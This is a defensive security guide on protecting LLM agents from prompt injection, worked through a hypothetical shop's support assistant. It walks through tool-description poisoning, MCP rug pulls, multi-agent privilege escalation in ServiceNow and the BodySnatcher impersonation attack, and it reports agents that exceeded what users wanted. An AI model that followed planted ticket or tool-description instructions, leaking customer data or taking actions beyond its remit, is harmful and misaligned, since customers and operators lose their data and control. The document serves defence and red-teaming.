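The attackers in the first two rows each lack at least one of the three things needed to steal data. The staff assistant still gives its attacker all three, so the shop would have to remove the comment tool or process the tickets one by one.

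Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that an agent that satisfies it can still give false information or send spam. For example, an assistant with A and C but no customer data could still email fraudulent offers in the shop's name. One of Meta's own examples is a public travel assistant, which is controlled partly by asking a human to confirm bookings and payments. If that human is the customer, this protects an honest traveller from a hostile web page, but it would not protect the shop from customer 1041, who would confirm their own false refund.

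### CaMeL: following each value

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session, even if most of what the assistant reads is harmless. Information-flow control is more selective. Software attaches labels to each piece of data, passes the labels on to everything derived from it, and checks them before the data goes anywhere.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and others published in 2025, combines such labels with two separate language models. Suppose customer 1041 asks, "Please email me the details of the order I complained about." Based on the account in Girrens and Wang, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

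1. A planning model reads the customer's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program before anyone has opened the ticket.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the tool results as values and never shows them to the planning model.
3. When the program needs something from the ticket, a second model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no tools and can't alter the program.
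4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with the people who may receive it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they differ from the access tokens that Hardy proposed.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with that tool's policy and runs or refuses the call.

The program might be:

```
ticket = get_ticket(latest)
number = extract(ticket, "order number")
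order  = find(list_orders(), number)
send_email(to = account_address, text = order)
```

If the ticket contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outsider, the planning model never reads it. The second model does, and may follow it, but it can only return a wrong value for `number`. The customer would then get details of the wrong order, or an error.

The labels matter when the program takes something more sensitive from the ticket. Suppose the customer had asked for a copy to go to "the address in my complaint", and the attacker's text supplies that address. The program is what the customer wanted, but the recipient's label shows that the address came from a ticket. The order's label permits only customer 1041 and the shop's staff to receive it, so the interpreter refuses the call.

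A person has to write these policies for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on the policies being correct and complete. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so if customer 1041 asks for customer 2077's orders, the planning model may write a program that fetches them. A policy that lets only customer 2077 and the staff receive those orders would still keep them out of the reply, as long as the shop wrote the policy and the planning model can't change it.

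### How labels combine

Labels usually record two things. Confidentiality is how secret a value is, and integrity is how far the company trusts its source. Take the simplest case, with c = 1 for private data and 0 for public data, and i = 1 for data the shop wrote and 0 for text from outsiders. A value that depends on two others gets the label

(c, i) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂)).

A summary of a private order and a stranger's note is therefore private and untrusted. Data may go from a source s to a destination d only if

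c_s ≤ c_d and i_s ≥ i_d.

The first condition keeps private data away from public destinations, and the second keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions. Both come from 1970s computer security research, the first from Bell and La Padula's work on confidentiality and the second from Biba's work on integrity.

Two levels are too few for the shop, because customer 1041's data is no more secret than customer 2077's. Girrens and Wang allow labels with no order between them, so each customer can have a separate label. A text that combines both customers' data then gets a label that bars both of them from reading it.

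Conditions need labels too, because the action a program takes can reveal the data it checked. Suppose a program sends an outsider a cheerful message if customer 1041 has paid and a dull one if not. Neither message contains customer data, but the outsider learns whether the customer has paid. SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, therefore labels every action inside a condition as at least as secret as the data that decided the condition, and no more trusted than that data.

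### FIDES and SPA

CaMeL's planner can't change its plan after seeing a result. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, lets the planner alternate between reading results and proposing calls. FIDES keeps a combined label for everything the planner has read. Once the planner reads an outsider's ticket, the label's integrity drops, and the software refuses any later call that requires a trusted context. The planner can react to what it reads, but reading a customer's refund request may block it from calling `issue_refund`.

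An assistant that remembers earlier requests can also be attacked through what it has stored. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains the attacker's bank account and a hidden instruction. The harm can come on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner then reads the stored invoice, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the planner ignores the instruction, the payment may go to the attacker's account.

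SPA's planner writes one complete plan for each request, and software checks all the plan's data flows before any tool runs. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request without showing the planner the error, so nobody can find a plan that passes by trying repeatedly. SPA keeps the results of earlier requests with their labels. If a later request is to pay a stored invoice, for example, the planner receives only a description of the invoice, such as its format and what it represents. The invoice's contents are used when the plan runs, but they are still marked as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted payee stops the payment.

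SPA treats the answer to the user as a destination with its own policy. If part of an answer isn't allowed, the software blanks out that part and delivers the rest. The shop could use this to remove an employee's note about suspected fraud from a reply about a delivery.

### What these systems cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on their own version of it with several requests per session. The attacker's text used the correct sequence of tools for each task.

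| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning before reading stopped nearly every attack even without the label checks. In the single-request test, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks and none succeeded with them, but the checks also cut the number of tasks SPA completed by nearly half. SPA rejected about 53% of the plans, mostly because they used an untrusted result in a sensitive call. Legitimate tasks often require this, as when someone asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email.

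This test may undervalue the labels. Girrens and Wang note that the attack mainly plants instructions in tool results and hardly uses text that takes effect only on a later request. Labels would be more useful against an attacker who doesn't change the plan but supplies a false account number.

Li and colleagues ran CaMeL again in 2026, using the same model as planner and reader. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0.0%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. CaMeL also calls the models repeatedly to write and run its programs, so the average task in a subset of 200 cases took 81.7 seconds instead of 6.31, which is longer than most customers would wait for an update on a parcel.

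Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ToolFence, so they had an interest in the result. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent. CaMeL let through no attacks on AgentDojo, but it let through 10.4% on ASB, 12.3% on MCPTox and 35.2% on AgentLAB. MCPTox hides its attacks in tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planner reads before it writes the program.

Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling single fields instead of whole records, or by raising a value's integrity after an explicit check. The shop can run such a check on an order number in a ticket. Once software has confirmed that the order belongs to customer 1041, the number is safe to use for a lookup, no matter who wrote it.

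No such check exists for most of a ticket's text. If the shop requires trusted data in `reply`, the assistant can't tell customer 1041 what their own complaint contains. If it accepts untrusted data, a fraudster's phone number in the ticket can reach the customer as part of the shop's answer.

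## What happens when the tools or agents behind the allowlist change?

The shop's developers wrote all eight of the assistant's tools, so each name on the allowlist refers to code and a description that they control. That changes if the shop connects an outside tool, such as `track_parcel`, which its courier offers through an MCP server. The courier writes both the description the model reads and the code that runs, and it can change either without changing the name. The execution layer checks the name at every call, so a changed tool still passes that check.

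### Instructions in a tool's description

The model receives the description of every tool it is offered, including tools it never calls. An attacker who controls one description can put an instruction in it, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. For example, the description of `track_parcel` could include a rule that all emails must go through a certain "relay" address. The model might then follow this rule when it calls `send_email`.

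Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a benchmark of 1,348 such attacks from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test adds a poisoned tool to a server's real ones and gives the model a harmless request. The attack succeeds only if the model does the harm with one of the legitimate tools. The researchers tested 20 model settings with three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Example | Average attack success rate |
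|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tool imitates a useful one | a clock tool whose description requires reading a private key first | 36.7% |
| The description sets a rule for other tools | a "security check" that requires reading the key before any file operation | 26.7% |
| The description changes an argument of another tool | a rule that replaces the recipient of an email | 46.7% |

Across all settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded, rising to 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned before answering, with the success rate against Qwen3-8B rising from 14.0% to 41.8%.

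Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the attacks still often worked in Li and colleagues' 2026 tests. MCPTox also counts the calls a model proposes, without an execution layer that could block them. If the shop's `send_email` accepts only the address on the account, a poisoned description can't redirect the email.

A tool allowlist that only blocks calls to the poisoned tool doesn't stop this attack, because the tool's description can influence the model without the tool being called. The shop also has to keep the descriptions of unapproved tools out of the model's input.

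### An extra call after the customer's task

A poisoned description can also make the model call an extra tool while still completing the user's task. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) assume that a company has connected an attacker's server alongside a legitimate one. A description on the attacker's server contains an instruction to log every conversation. The model completes the user's task, then sends the attacker's logging tool the user's request, the name of the server it used, that server's response and its own answer.

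The researchers tested four models on 555 requests across five servers. In two of the 20 combinations, GPT-5 couldn't produce valid tool calls, so the attack had no chance to work. In the other 18, it succeeded 62.6% to 100% of the time. The PayPal server, which handles invoices, orders and disputes, is the closest to the shop:

| Model | Attack success rate | Logged fields that were correct | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
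|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 79.5% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 94.6% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 90.5% | 76.8% | 77.8% |

A customer would get the right answer about as often as before and have no reason to complain. The attack was more noticeable on the GitHub and Mapbox servers, where GPT-5 completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks than it did without the attack.

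Filters did poorly against poisoned tool descriptions. With GPT-4o on GitHub, the attack succeeded 62.6% of the time without a defence, 59.6% when the software repeated the user's request, and 55.4% when another model checked the descriptions. The detector DataSentinel missed all 100 poisoned descriptions. Another detector caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones. Ordinary descriptions also contain instructions, since they explain when and how to call a tool.

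The researchers reproduced the attack in two products, Cursor and Claude Desktop, but didn't test the flagship models of late 2026. They also didn't test a tool allowlist, which would stop the attack if the logging tool weren't on it. An allowlist would not help if the shop had approved everything on the server, or if the attacker collected the data through an approved tool, for example by giving `track_parcel` a free-text field called "notes".

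### Changes after approval

A supplier can also offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then alter it. *ETDI* (2025) calls this a rug pull and explains that MCP clients, the programs that connect a model to servers, typically don't recheck a tool's full definition before each call. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several ways to do it, such as rewriting the description, moving the server to another address, or changing the code behind the same interface. The attacker may also be someone other than the supplier who compromises a software package the server depends on.

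In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, the identifiers stayed the same while a description or destination changed. The remote address of 370 servers moved to a different host under the same registry name. As with the expired domain in ForcedLeak, an approved name can end up pointing to a different destination.

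These numbers don't separate attacks from routine changes, so a company that changes its hosting provider looks the same in the data as one that has lost control of its server. They also miss changes to tool definitions, which the registry doesn't record. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a less alarming result from Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. The two findings are compatible, because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with a single version, cover almost a year and include changes of package and address.

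A tool can become more powerful without any change that looks hostile. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer. Its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. In the next version, it also accepted the name of the program that interprets the command, so a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer limited what could run. The researchers surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for new approval when a tool expands the inputs it accepts, although they couldn't settle this for two.

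Servers also add new tools. Ameur and colleagues counted 907 additions in 604 releases of 39 servers. The shop's closed list would block the new tools, but it has to record which server each tool belongs to. Otherwise, a second server could register its own `track_parcel`, and the software might send the shop's calls there. Metere calls this tool-name shadowing.

### Pinning and its limits

Pinning ties an approval to an exact version of a tool. The shop stores a fingerprint of the tool's description and input format, and the execution layer suspends the tool if either changes. If the shop runs the server program itself, it can pin the code too.

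The drawback of pinning descriptions and input formats is the number of approvals it requires. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, pinning would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools. For popular third-party servers, that is about eight per release, and an employee who gets that many requests will probably stop reading them.

They propose a rule that requires approval less often. An update passes automatically if no argument accepts a value that the old version would have refused, much as Progent lets a policy become stricter without approval. This reduced the number of approvals to 645. But the rule ignores updates that change only the description, so a poisoned description would pass. The shop could cover this gap by showing the model only its own descriptions of outside tools, which would take an afternoon to write for a handful of tools.

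None of these comparisons detects new behaviour behind an unchanged interface. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case in DBHub, a database server. In version 0.22.2, one call changed the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. A company that had pinned the older version would have kept the flaw, so companies that pin versions need someone to follow security updates.

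*ProbeID* (2026) tests behaviour directly by repeating recorded calls and comparing the answers. The shop could repeat a lookup of an old parcel number, but it couldn't keep paying test refunds, and a malicious server might behave normally during the tests. *ETDI* proposes signed tool definitions instead. A signature proves that a definition came from the supplier, but it offers little protection if the supplier is the attacker.

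The courier runs its own server, so the shop can't pin the server's code, but it can limit what the server receives. If the execution layer sends only a parcel number and rejects any other argument, a hostile version of `track_parcel` receives little information about the customer. Its answer could still contain an injection, so the shop has to treat it as untrusted text.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

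An approved agent can also gain capabilities when the company adds other agents that it can call. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle support requests, and its Now Assist agents can find and call one another. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, found that an attacker could exploit this through the text of a ticket.

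Three default settings made the attack possible. The available language models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to the other agents on its team. AppOmni writes that administrators often don't realise that the software has grouped their agents.

Costello used two ready-made agents. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

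1. He created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's.
2. As this user, he filed a ticket with an instruction to copy the text of someone else's ticket into it. The instruction also suggested finding another agent if the first one couldn't do this.
3. An administrator asked the categorising agent to process the ticket.
4. That agent called on the record agent, which opened the other ticket and copied its text.
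5. The user opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

The access rules had correctly kept this user out of the other ticket. But the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, which covered both tickets. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

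When Costello reported this, ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default settings. He wants agent discovery to be opt-in, so that each organisation decides whether it needs it.

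Specialised agents that cooperate can do work that none of them could do alone. That is a reason for ServiceNow to offer automatic grouping, but not to turn it on by default. Under Costello's proposal, companies that had never noticed the feature would be safer with it off, and others could still switch it on. Those that did would remain exposed, so AppOmni also advises splitting agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task.

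### A helper agent in the shop

To see what an agent can do, the shop has to count the tools of every agent it can reach. Let T(b) be the tools on agent b's own allowlist, and R(a) the set containing agent a and all agents it can call, directly or through others. Then

Effective(a) = the union of T(b) over all b in R(a).

Suppose the shop has limited its assistant to `get_profile`, `list_orders`, `get_ticket` and `reply`, with the customer number taken from the login. The shop then adds a helper agent that finds duplicate accounts for employees. The helper can call `search_customers` and uses the service account. A developer lets the assistant call the helper too, because customers sometimes ask about orders from an old account.

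1. Customer 1041 asks the assistant to have its colleague find everyone called Smith.
2. The assistant passes the request to the helper.
3. The helper proposes `search_customers`. The tool is on the helper's list, so the execution layer runs it across all 200,000 records.
4. The helper returns the list of Smiths, and the assistant sends it to customer 1041 with `reply`.

Each agent stayed within its own allowlist. A developer who reviewed only the assistant's list would have found nothing wrong with it.

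The remedy is to let permissions shrink, and never grow, when one agent calls another. The execution layer attaches customer 1041's session to the request, and the helper gets only the records that both the session and its own permissions cover:

Scope(helper in this chat) = Scope(session) ∩ Scope(helper).

The search can now return only customer 1041's own record. The server has to supply the session, because otherwise the assistant could pass on a false claim that an employee is asking.

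This also stops the helper from doing what the developer wanted, because the customer's old account is a different record. The shop could have the customer prove access to the old email address with a one-time code, then add that one account to the session.

In the ServiceNow test, limiting the agents to the rights of the person who started the task didn't help, because that person was an administrator. If the record agent had also been limited to what the categorising agent could do, it couldn't have changed the ticket. That limit would also block every legitimate update the categorising agent delegates, so the company would have to approve specific exceptions, such as changing a ticket's category.

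### BodySnatcher

These limits depend on the software correctly identifying who started the conversation. That identification failed in AppOmni's BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, which Willing (2026) reported in January in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*.

ServiceNow lets outside chat programs send messages to its agents. Each program proves its identity with a secret key, and ServiceNow then links the sender to an account. AppOmni found that a new set of these connections used the same key for every ServiceNow customer and linked people by email address alone. Anyone with the key and an administrator's email address could message the agents as that administrator, without a password or a second login step.

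Costello used this to run the record agent, which ServiceNow shipped to all customers of its agent software. He had it create a new user and make that user an administrator. The agent needed confirmation before each change, but Costello was posing as the person who had to confirm. He couldn't see the agent's questions, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval.

The agent followed instructions from what looked like a real administrator, so the attack did not involve prompt injection. Still, the agent made a weak login far more damaging. AppOmni judged that without agents, an attacker could do little more than send IT staff misleading messages.

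The attack also worked on agents that the company had not deployed to any chat channel, as long as they were active. A company could therefore have checked every agent its staff used and still missed the one the attacker needed.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the key and removed the record agent. The entry in GCVE, a public database of security flaws, lists no known exploitation. AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents. It recommends a second login step when linking accounts, a review before any agent goes live, and the removal of agents that nobody has used for 90 days.

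### Reviewing the list

An allowlist tends to grow, because people ask for missing tools but rarely complain about unused ones. The shop could review every entry each quarter to check who still needs it, which server it points to, what arguments it accepts and which agents can reach it. If nobody can say why an entry is there, the shop can disable it and see whether anyone objects.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and rechecking all servers at regular intervals. Although Bharti found that the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of changes, the paper finds that rechecking only the servers that change frequently misses changes at those with a quiet history. With quarterly reviews, if a supplier rewrites a description the day after a review, the shop might not review the change for three months unless the software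 suspends the tool automatically.

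## What do human approval, volume limits and logs add?

If an employee asks the staff assistant to email an invoice to a customer's accountant, software can't confirm the accountant's address because the shop has no record of it. An attacker's address from a planted ticket would pass the same checks. The shop can have a person review such a call before it runs. It can also limit how many records a session can read, and keep a log that helps it notice and investigate attacks.

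### Which calls can wait for a person

Human approval suits tool calls that are rare, hard to undo and not urgent. In the shop, these are refunds above $100, changes to a customer's contact details, and emails to addresses that aren't on the account. A customer owed $240 can usually wait until the afternoon, but one who asks "where is my order?" expects an answer at once, so `list_orders` has to run without approval.

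The number of calls that need approval also matters. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day with four tool calls each. Reviewing all 8,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take about 67 hours of work a day. If only 40 need approval, one employee can spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours.

A large refund would go like this:

1. The model proposes `issue_refund` for a $240 coffee machine.
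2. The execution layer applies its ordinary rules first, so that nobody has to review a call that software can refuse. It then stores the call instead of running it.
3. The model learns that the refund is waiting and tells the customer.
4. An employee approves the refund on a separate page, and the execution layer runs the stored call once.

The approval has to apply to the stored arguments. If the model could fill them in again after the employee had agreed, an injection could change them. The software should also add up each account's refunds over a month. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the $100 limit by claiming for three items separately.

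Someone other than the requester must approve each request. Otherwise customer 1041 could approve their own false refund, much as Costello approved his own changes in the BodySnatcher attack.

### What the approver has to see

A prompt that asks only "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives an employee no reason to refuse. For a hijacked email, the approval page should show something like this:

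| Item | What the employee sees | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Has anyone dealt with this complaint?" | the employee who is using the assistant |
| Recipient | an address never used on this account | a ticket filed through the contact form without a login |
| Content | names and addresses of 40 customers | `search_customers` |

Most employees would reject this request within seconds. The execution layer has to fill in the approval page from the actual call and the shop's records, because a summary written by the model could repeat the attacker's false claims.

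The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes tests in which approval prompts failed for two reasons. Researchers planted text that imitated facts an agent relies on, such as a comment's author or the ID of a button. One browser agent asked before clicking but didn't tell the user which element it would click or why. Coding assistants explained their reasoning but based it on the forged facts.

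An employee who approves a change of email address needs confirmation from the old address as well as the tool call's actual arguments, because the arguments don't show whether the person in the chat owns the account.

### The dispute after PipeLeak

Salesforce responded to PipeLeak, the lead-form attack on Agentforce, by calling the leak "configuration-specific" and pointing to its optional approval setting. Capsule answered that manual approval undermines the purpose of an autonomous agent, CSO Online reports. Its chief executive, Paz, told VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent."

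Paz's objection is strong against requiring approval for every action, but Salesforce did not need to require that. An agent can read 50 leads, compare them and draft an email without interruption, and need approval only before sending it. This still saves the employee most of the work. The same VentureBeat article recommends approval for outgoing communication as an interim measure, and CISO Whisperer also advises a manual review before sensitive data leaves the company.

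Capsule has a better case on the default settings. A company that connected the agent to a public form had no approval step unless it found and turned on the optional setting. According to a statement relayed by Claw Times, Salesforce later made confirmation the default for email actions, which suggests that it accepted this point in practice.

Both companies had something to gain. Salesforce's description moved responsibility to its customers, while Capsule sells an automated alternative to approval.

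The new default also covers only email. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports on SalesBleed, a later set of weaknesses that exposed CRM data through prompt injection and DNS exfiltration. DNS translates web names into network addresses. If software looks up a name such as `14-mill-road.attacker.example`, the attacker's server can receive the customer's street address as part of the name. The agent sends no email, so a confirmation step for emails never appears.

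### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the assistant used to ask by default before every file change and every command it ran on the user's computer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

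A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything it presents. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Anthropic tested human approval more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

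Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little at stake because they worked in a practice environment, not on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. People protecting their own files might read more carefully.

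The percentages don't transfer to the shop's support staff. A programmer gets approval prompts in the middle of other work and has to judge technical commands. An employee with a queue of 40 refunds a day is there to review them, and can check an amount and a courier's record without special training. But support staff approve payments of company money, often under pressure to close cases quickly. Both groups are likely to approve requests out of habit, since nearly every request they see is harmless.

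Fewer approval prompts should help, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The shop can test its own staff by occasionally adding a fake refund request with an obvious fault to the queue. If employees approve most of the fakes, the approval step adds delay but little protection.

A model could replace the human approver, but it also makes errors. In the March tests, Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. This would be a serious weakness in the shop, where the user may be the attacker. Anthropic says the classifier can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

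Claude Code calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The shop could likewise send a customer chat to an employee after three refused calls.

### Twenty records per session

The staff assistant has to be able to open any customer's record, so the shop can't limit it to one customer in advance. It can limit how many records a session opens. If N is the number of records and k the limit, copying the whole database takes at least

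N / k = 200,000 / 20 = 10,000 sessions.

Without the limit, one hijacked session might be enough. In Capsule's PipeLeak test, the agent never reached one.

The software has to count records rather than calls or messages, because a model can call a single-record action several times, as Tenable found, or put dozens of records in one email. A search that returns 20 customers should therefore use up the whole allowance, and any helper agent should share that allowance.

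Someone who has stolen an employee's login could still open a new session every second and copy the whole database in under three hours. The shop also needs a daily limit for each employee. At 300 records a day, copying the database through one account would take 667 days.

The shop can base its limits on past work. If nearly all sessions open fewer than 12 records, a limit of 20 will rarely interrupt anyone. The employee who needs to read 300 complaints would have to ask a supervisor for a higher limit, and a hostile ticket among the 300 could then cause the assistant to open records up to that higher limit.

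None of this protects a single targeted customer. If an abusive former partner wants customer 2077's new address, one lookup is enough, so a limit of 20 would not prevent it. Lowering the limit reduces the largest possible theft, but even a limit of one would allow that lookup.

The shop can also limit total refunds, for example to $5,000 a day. An attacker who reaches the limit will block honest customers' refunds until an employee steps in, so the shop should send requests above the limit to an employee instead of rejecting them.

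### What to log

When customer 2077 complains that a stranger knows their address, the shop has to find out which session read it and why. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, recommends a decision record for each request, to prepare for the case where the model follows a planted instruction. For the shop's original attack, with the narrower allowlist in place, the log might look like this:

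| Proposed call | Arguments | Source of each argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | customer 1041, ticket 881 | login; customer's message | ran |
| `search_customers` | "a" | ticket 881 | refused, not on the list |
| `send_email` | outside address, text | ticket 881; written by the model | refused, not on the list |
| `reply` | text | written by the model | ran |

The log has to include refused calls, as ToolFence's does, because they are often the clearest sign of an attack. Each entry also needs the time, the session, the person logged in, the version of the rules and the name of anyone who approved the call.

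The software can use argument binding to trace where some values came from. For others, it can check whether the same text appears in an earlier message or tool result, but this fails if the model has reworded the value.

A log that copies every address and complaint becomes a second customer database. The shop can store customer and ticket numbers in the main log and keep the full text separately, where fewer people can read it. If the shop uses a model to search the logs, that model will read the attacker's text too, so it shouldn't have tools that change or send anything.

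### Patterns that show an attack

One refused call may be an ordinary mistake by the model. These patterns deserve more attention:

- a session opens customer numbers in sequence, such as 2077, 2078 and 2079
- the assistant proposes an email or refund during a question about delivery
- the same outside address or bank account appears in several customers' sessions
- sessions with different customers produce refused calls after reading similar tickets
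- a customer keeps rewording a request after each refusal

Software that examines one message or call at a time misses several of these. VentureBeat advises companies to combine sources, such as Copilot Studio's activity logs and the decisions of any outside software that approves or blocks its tool calls. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that recording an agent's actions is a solvable problem, but inferring its intent can't always work. CrowdStrike sells products based on recording agents' actions.

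False alarms can tire the people who check them, just as approval requests tire approvers. With 2,000 conversations a day, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 20 false alarms.

Detecting a leak after the email is sent doesn't recover the data. The shop can block the attacker's address, delete the planted ticket and warn the affected customers, but it can't remove an email from someone else's mailbox. Meta noticed the Instagram attacks only after about six weeks, and it couldn't undo what attackers had read by then.

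For this reason, a serious alert should stop the session before its next call. The shop could also hold the staff assistant's outgoing emails for ten minutes to give the software time to compare them with other sessions. The shop can't hold replies in a live chat this way.

### Testing the whole system

Before release, the shop should attack a copy of the whole system, including the model, tools, rules and chat window. The copy needs invented customers and a mail server that catches every message.

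Each invented customer should have marker values that appear nowhere else, such as a street called "Heronwick 7731". If customer 2077's marker turns up in an email, a web request, another customer's ticket or a reply to customer 1041, data has leaked. An attacker may evade this search by having the model spell the marker backwards, so the test should also check in the log whether customer 1041's session opened customer 2077's record.

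The first round of tests can run without a model. A script sends forbidden calls directly to the execution layer. For example, during customer 1041's session, it calls every tool with customer number 2077. The execution layer should refuse each call or return only customer 1041's data, and any failure is a bug to fix before release.

The second round puts hostile text into every entry point, from the chat to old tickets, and repeats each attempt because a model's behaviour varies. For Anthropic's August results, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, so counting only the 72 scenarios raises the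 upper limit to about 4%.

Testing a repair with attacks hidden from the developers shows whether it works beyond the examples they have seen. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld a second. After the repair, auto mode caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. After a repair, the shop should therefore rerun its old tests and include ordinary customer requests to check that the assistant can still answer them.

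The same applies after any change to the model, the system prompt, a tool or the allowlist. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Håkon Måløy found that hidden text in a document could make Copilot halve the figures in a report. Microsoft first blocked his original wording and later upgraded the model to GPT-5.5. By Måløy's account, reworded instructions worked on GPT-5.6 the next day, which a test using only his original wording would have missed.

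The shop can also put invented marker records in its live database and raise an alarm whenever someone opens one. If 200 of the 200,000 records are markers, a thief who opens 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of opening at least one. The chance falls to about 2% if the session stops at 20 records, and a thief who opens only customer 2077's record will never trigger the alarm.
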